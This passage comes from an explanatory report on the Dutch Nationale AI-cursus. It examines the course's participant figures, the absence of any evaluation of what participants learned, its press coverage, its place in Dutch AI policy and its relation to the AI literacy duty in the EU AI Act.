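Growth slowed after that. The rise from 170,000 to 300,000 took almost two years, or roughly 5,600 people a month. At that pace, the course would reach 850,000 around the end of 2030.

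The figure of 500,000 would be just under 3% of the Dutch population if all the participants lived in the Netherlands. Stolze's speaker profile at nexxworks gives it for the Benelux, which also includes Belgium and Luxembourg. Waag refers only to "participants" and gives no source, so it may have taken the number from the organisers' publicity. HKU notes that by 2026 there were several general courses and others for particular industries or groups, so someone who took the basic course, the ethics course and the one for the creative industries could be counted three times in the total.

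### Who took part, and what did they learn?

The published figures give little information about the participants beyond their employers and the ages of the youngest and oldest. They include no breakdown by education, income, sex or region. The rankings from 2020 consist mostly of large organisations, which can email a link to thousands of people. People without a job are not in these rankings, although they are more likely than most to depend on a benefit that a government system helps to decide. The libraries were a sensible way to reach this group, but there is no published count of the people who took the course there.

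No published study appears to have tested what participants knew before and after the course. A certificate shows that someone went through all the tracks. The quizzes test whether people can answer a question soon after reading the text, not whether they can recognise an algorithm at work a year later.

*Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, the Dutch government's October 2022 response to a report by its scientific advisory council, stated that people learn through the course what AI is and is not, and how it works, but offered no evidence for this. The government also announced yearly monitoring of the population's digital skills and knowledge of technology, but a national average could not isolate the effect of one course.

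The course also won gold in the citizenship category of the Human Capital Excellence awards, its organisers announced in De Nationale AI-Cursus' *In de prijzen!*. The prize honours programmes that teach people skills that improve their economic security. The organisers congratulated RMMBR, one of the supporters at the launch, on designing and producing the course. Their announcement did not mention any test of what participants had learned.

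The closest thing to evidence on learning is the organisers' own evaluation. According to Computable, participants told the organisers that the basic course had mainly left them with new questions. A reader commenting on that article asked for independent reviews, citing the Dutch saying about a butcher inspecting his own meat.

The request was fair, and a proper test would not have been very difficult. The organisers could have given the course to some of an employer's staff a few months before the rest, then asked both groups the same questions. Comparing people who signed up with people who did not would be less reliable, because those who sign up are probably already more interested in AI and may learn about it elsewhere.

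Measuring attitudes would be harder, because Stolze's aims of reassuring people and making them more critical can conflict. Before running a survey, the organisers would have to decide whether someone who finishes the course more worried about discrimination counts as a success.

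## How did the Dutch press and government respond?

Early coverage of the course was friendly, and much of it came from the organisers. Computable based its launch article on their press release and quoted nobody outside the project. On the news site IO+, Brouwers ran the same quotes in English and credited them to Brainport, which promotes the Eindhoven technology region and supported the course.

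Nobody seems to have edited the English version on IO+ closely. In Dutch, the organisers asked how to prevent algorithms from increasing inequality or producing *eenheidsworst* (literally "uniform sausage", meaning bland sameness). In the English version, the second danger became "creating unity", which most readers would take for a benefit.

Other early reports were no more critical. Amsterdam Science Park passed on the organisers' text and named the four University of Amsterdam researchers who taught in the course. The magazine Entropy quoted the developer and promised readers that after five hours they would really understand what AI means. The universities of Leiden and Delft wrote about a project in which their own staff took part. Yet Leiden published the most useful facts, including how the organisers funded the course and how few people had finished it.

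Hoebe's interview in Het Parool was the newspaper's own work, but it was not much tougher. Her most sceptical question was whether the subject mattered mainly to software developers, which let Stolze explain why everyone should learn about it. She did not ask who had paid for the course or what his company stood to gain. The biography beside the interview misspelled Aigency as "Agency", so readers could not tell from the name that its business was AI. She gave the number of participants but not the number who had finished, which Leiden University had put at only 600 the month before.

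The editors headlined the interview "No fear of smart computer", which matched Stolze's message. He complained about film robots in the interview, but the editors illustrated it with a photograph of Sophia, a humanoid robot, at a technology festival. The organisers were evidently content with the page, since they put it on the course's website.

Computable, IO+ and Het Parool quoted no critics in these articles, and none of them asked whether a course with so many corporate partners should be called national. Computable did print the full list of backers. A reader who commented on its 2022 article about the ethics course asked for independent reviews, which was more critical than anything in the three publications' articles.

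### A recommendation in a box

The course opened before the Netherlands had a national AI strategy. In November 2018, a month before sign-up began, the employers' federation VNO-NCW and others published the report *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"). VNO-NCW also supported the course, so it was promoting AI to the government and the public at about the same time.

The Dutch government later called the report an important building block for its Strategic Action Plan for AI, and used it to argue that the country had to hurry. The argument was mainly economic: companies might take their research elsewhere, small firms were slow to adopt AI, and the Netherlands could end up dependent on others in markets where the winner takes nearly everything.

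The government published the plan on 8 October 2019, about nine months after the first lessons went online. In it, the government acknowledged that many other countries already had a strategy. It mentioned the course once, in a box headed "What is AI?", telling readers who wanted an understandable explanation that they could take the Nationale AI-cursus for free.

This was a useful endorsement, but the box defined AI differently from the course. The government used the European Commission's definition, under which AI systems show intelligent behaviour by analysing their surroundings and acting with some independence to reach specific goals. Unlike the course's definition, it does not require a system to learn, so a system with fixed rules could count as AI under the government's definition but not under the course's.

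Despite the endorsement, the course does not appear in the plan's list of actions or in its annex on funding, which put central government's spending on AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year. For training, the government instead planned for the Ministry of Economic Affairs to start a programme on new technology in education with a course called "AI in a Day", and for the Chamber of Commerce to give small businesses practical information about AI from 2020.

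The government set aside over €200 million a year for the biggest item, a personal training budget for everyone below the state pension age. It noted that courses mostly attracted people with higher education and employees with permanent contracts. A free online course removes the cost for everyone else, but they still need time and a reason to start, which employers often provide.

The government promised to add digital literacy to the school curriculum, with a legal basis planned for 2021. It wrote that companies could help by investing and making staff available, but were not yet doing so in an organised way. It did not mention the junior course, whose first lesson Queen Máxima had already attended, or the secondary school edition, which opened with KPN as a partner three days after the plan appeared. Several passages describe the summer of 2019 as still to come, so officials probably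 wrote much of the plan before the school lessons began.

### Courses for civil servants

The government also promised to improve civil servants' knowledge of AI. As an example, it cited a digital series of AI courses that RADIO, the government academy that had supported the launch, made available to every civil servant. The promise appears in the chapter on public services and again in the list of actions, but neither passage names the Nationale AI-cursus.

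The series was probably connected to the Nationale AI-cursus. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, a country report dated February 2020, describes the series as "a national online course on AI" for civil servants. It links those words to an address on RADIO's website that ends in the name of the Nationale AI-cursus.

RADIO therefore very probably offered the course to civil servants, but this does not establish what the series consisted of. The course has eight tracks and could itself be described as a series, but RADIO may also have listed it alongside its own courses. The Commission's staff were summarising the Dutch plan, and whoever added the link may have looked for a course that seemed to match.

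The government wanted officials to consider equal treatment, privacy and human dignity from the start of designing an AI system, which would take technical, legal, ethical and organisational expertise. A four- or five-hour introduction can help officials recognise these issues, but it cannot prepare them to design or buy a system that handles them well.

Three years later, getting civil servants to take any AI course was still a problem. In *Leren over AI* ("Learning about AI"), Van den Hoogen (2022) presented RADIO's experience to members of ECP, which had also supported the launch of the Nationale AI-cursus. On one slide, he said he would explain why not everyone in government was taking AI courses yet.

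His explanation was that employees and employers want training for different reasons. Employees learn when they have to, when their employer allows it, or when it helps their careers. Employers want the training to be useful for the work and worth the time it takes. A course can easily satisfy only one side. For example, an official may enjoy learning about Spotify's recommendations while a manager sees no benefit for the department.

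Van den Hoogen recommended that organisations decide to learn as teams and focus on problems from their own work. RADIO's method started with basic knowledge, then moved to experience from another field, application in the team's own setting, and action. A general online course fits the first step. The other steps require colleagues and a real case, such as a system their department is about to buy.

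His slides do not mention the Nationale AI-cursus, but they do give reason for caution about the organisers' 2020 rankings of employers. Many people in a department can enrol without the department changing how it works.

### Flanders and the AI Coalition

In the first half of 2020, Samsung and the Universiteit van Vlaanderen, which presents academic research to the general public, were preparing a Flemish version of the course. The Belgian edition of Computable reported that its eight lessons would have the same titles as the Dutch ones. Professors from Flemish universities would provide the explanations, and local examples would replace the Dutch ones. The makers planned to open it that summer and perhaps add a French version for Wallonia later.

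The Belgian article repeated questions from the organisers' launch text about how the technology works, who is responsible, and how to avoid *eenheidsworst* (bland uniformity). Computable had first printed them more than a year earlier.

The article also reported that the course had 70,000 participants after a little over a year. The organisers celebrated reaching 170,000 in October 2020, so the next 100,000 joined in well under a year, faster than the first 70,000. That fits Stolze's view that the pandemic helped the course grow, although the school editions may account for part of the increase.

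The Dutch public soon had another free course, Elements of AI, which offered more theory than Stolze's. When the Netherlands AI Coalition began offering it, Tilburg University introduced it in July 2021 by explaining that much of the population still knew little about AI and that misconceptions were common. Nine months earlier, Stolze's team had celebrated meeting its target of reaching 1% of the population, which left most people still to be reached.

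The coalition (NL AIC) did not treat the two courses as rivals. It later worked with Stichting Lowercase, which it identified as Stolze's foundation, on courses for health care, farming and food, energy, education and the creative sector. It also listed the Nationale AI-cursus among the courses "we have already published", although the course had opened before the coalition existed. It said more than 300,000 people had completed the course, but others had used that number for everyone the course had reached.

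The format was adapted for professionals in editions such as the one for the creative sector. In that edition, Nadia Piet, the founder of AIxDesign, leads participants through ten tracks in about three hours. The broadcasters NPO and RTL explain how they use AI to make varied programmes, the news site NU.nl covers journalism, and the start-up Lalaland discusses artificial models. The coalition acknowledged that AI was eliminating some jobs in the sector as well as creating new ones. Still, the course aimed to show people how to use AI in their daily work, and employers could download publicity material to promote it to their staff.

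The coalition had its own reasons to teach people about AI. Its members wanted to speed up AI development in the Netherlands, and the government's plan named public acceptance of AI as one of the subjects they could work on together. Teaching people about AI can increase acceptance, but it may also give them better reasons to reject a system. A partnership that wants faster adoption has less incentive to teach those reasons well. Van Eck's lessons in the basic course help balance this by covering how government systems misjudge people.

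### Correcting false images of AI

In November 2021 the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the Dutch government, published the report *Opgave AI* ("The AI Task"). The report compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the computer, technologies that changed the whole of society. It derived five tasks for government from the history of such technologies. The first was "demystification", which meant increasing knowledge of AI and dealing with unrealistic ideas about it.

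This is close to what Stolze had told Hoebe about Hollywood robots two and a half years earlier. But the council's first recommendation, which Van den Hoogen quoted to his audience, was to make learning about AI and its use an explicit goal of government action. Stolze had asked citizens to study AI so that they could join the debate, and the council wanted the institutions that use AI to study it as well.

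The Dutch government (2022) accepted the advice in a letter to parliament on 7 October 2022. The letter does not name the course, and it leaves the council's individual recommendations to an annex. The government set aside €2 million a year from 2022 to 2026 for the public's digital knowledge and skills, so that everyone could think critically about AI's advantages and disadvantages.

The other measure the government announced under this heading was a register in which public bodies would have to list at least their high-risk algorithms. Someone who learns from a course that a municipality might be using an algorithm to assess them can check in the register whether it does. The two work best together, since an entry about a risk model means little to a reader who does not know what one is.

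The Dutch government also said it did not limit its policy to AI because simple algorithms, which the course's definition of AI leaves out, can have major consequences too.

### A legal duty to understand AI

Stolze addressed the general public again in April 2025 with 50 Dagen AI, his campaign of daily videos that ran until 28 May. The guests included the children's television presenter Tirsa With, Remy Gieling of the website AI.nl, and Enzo Knol, who had helped open the secondary school course. Computable presented the campaign as a response to the European Union's AI Act, but noted that Stolze was aiming at a wider audience than employees.

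The duty to make staff AI-literate, in Article 4 of the act, had applied since 2 February 2025, although Computable wrote that organisations would "soon" have to meet it. As adopted in 2024, the article requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. They have to take account of what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

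A general course can contribute to this but is unlikely to be enough. The Interior Ministry (BZK) explained in its *Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma*, a template for training programmes, that the work depends heavily on an organisation's type and size and on how much it uses AI. Each organisation therefore has to turn the template into its own plan. For example, a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants needs to know how the software can discriminate, while a colleague who drafts letters with a chatbot mainly needs to know that it can invent facts.

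The act's definition of AI literacy, as quoted in Utrecht University's *AI Literacy*, covers the knowledge of "affected persons" as well as that of the organisations supplying and using AI, but Article 4 does not require anyone to train those affected. For example, a benefits agency has to educate the officials who work with a scoring system, but not the people who receive the scores, who still depend on voluntary courses like Stolze's.

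In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing even the duty towards staff. Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would instead encourage organisations to promote AI literacy. Employers may therefore need to check whether the 2024 wording is still in force before relying on it.
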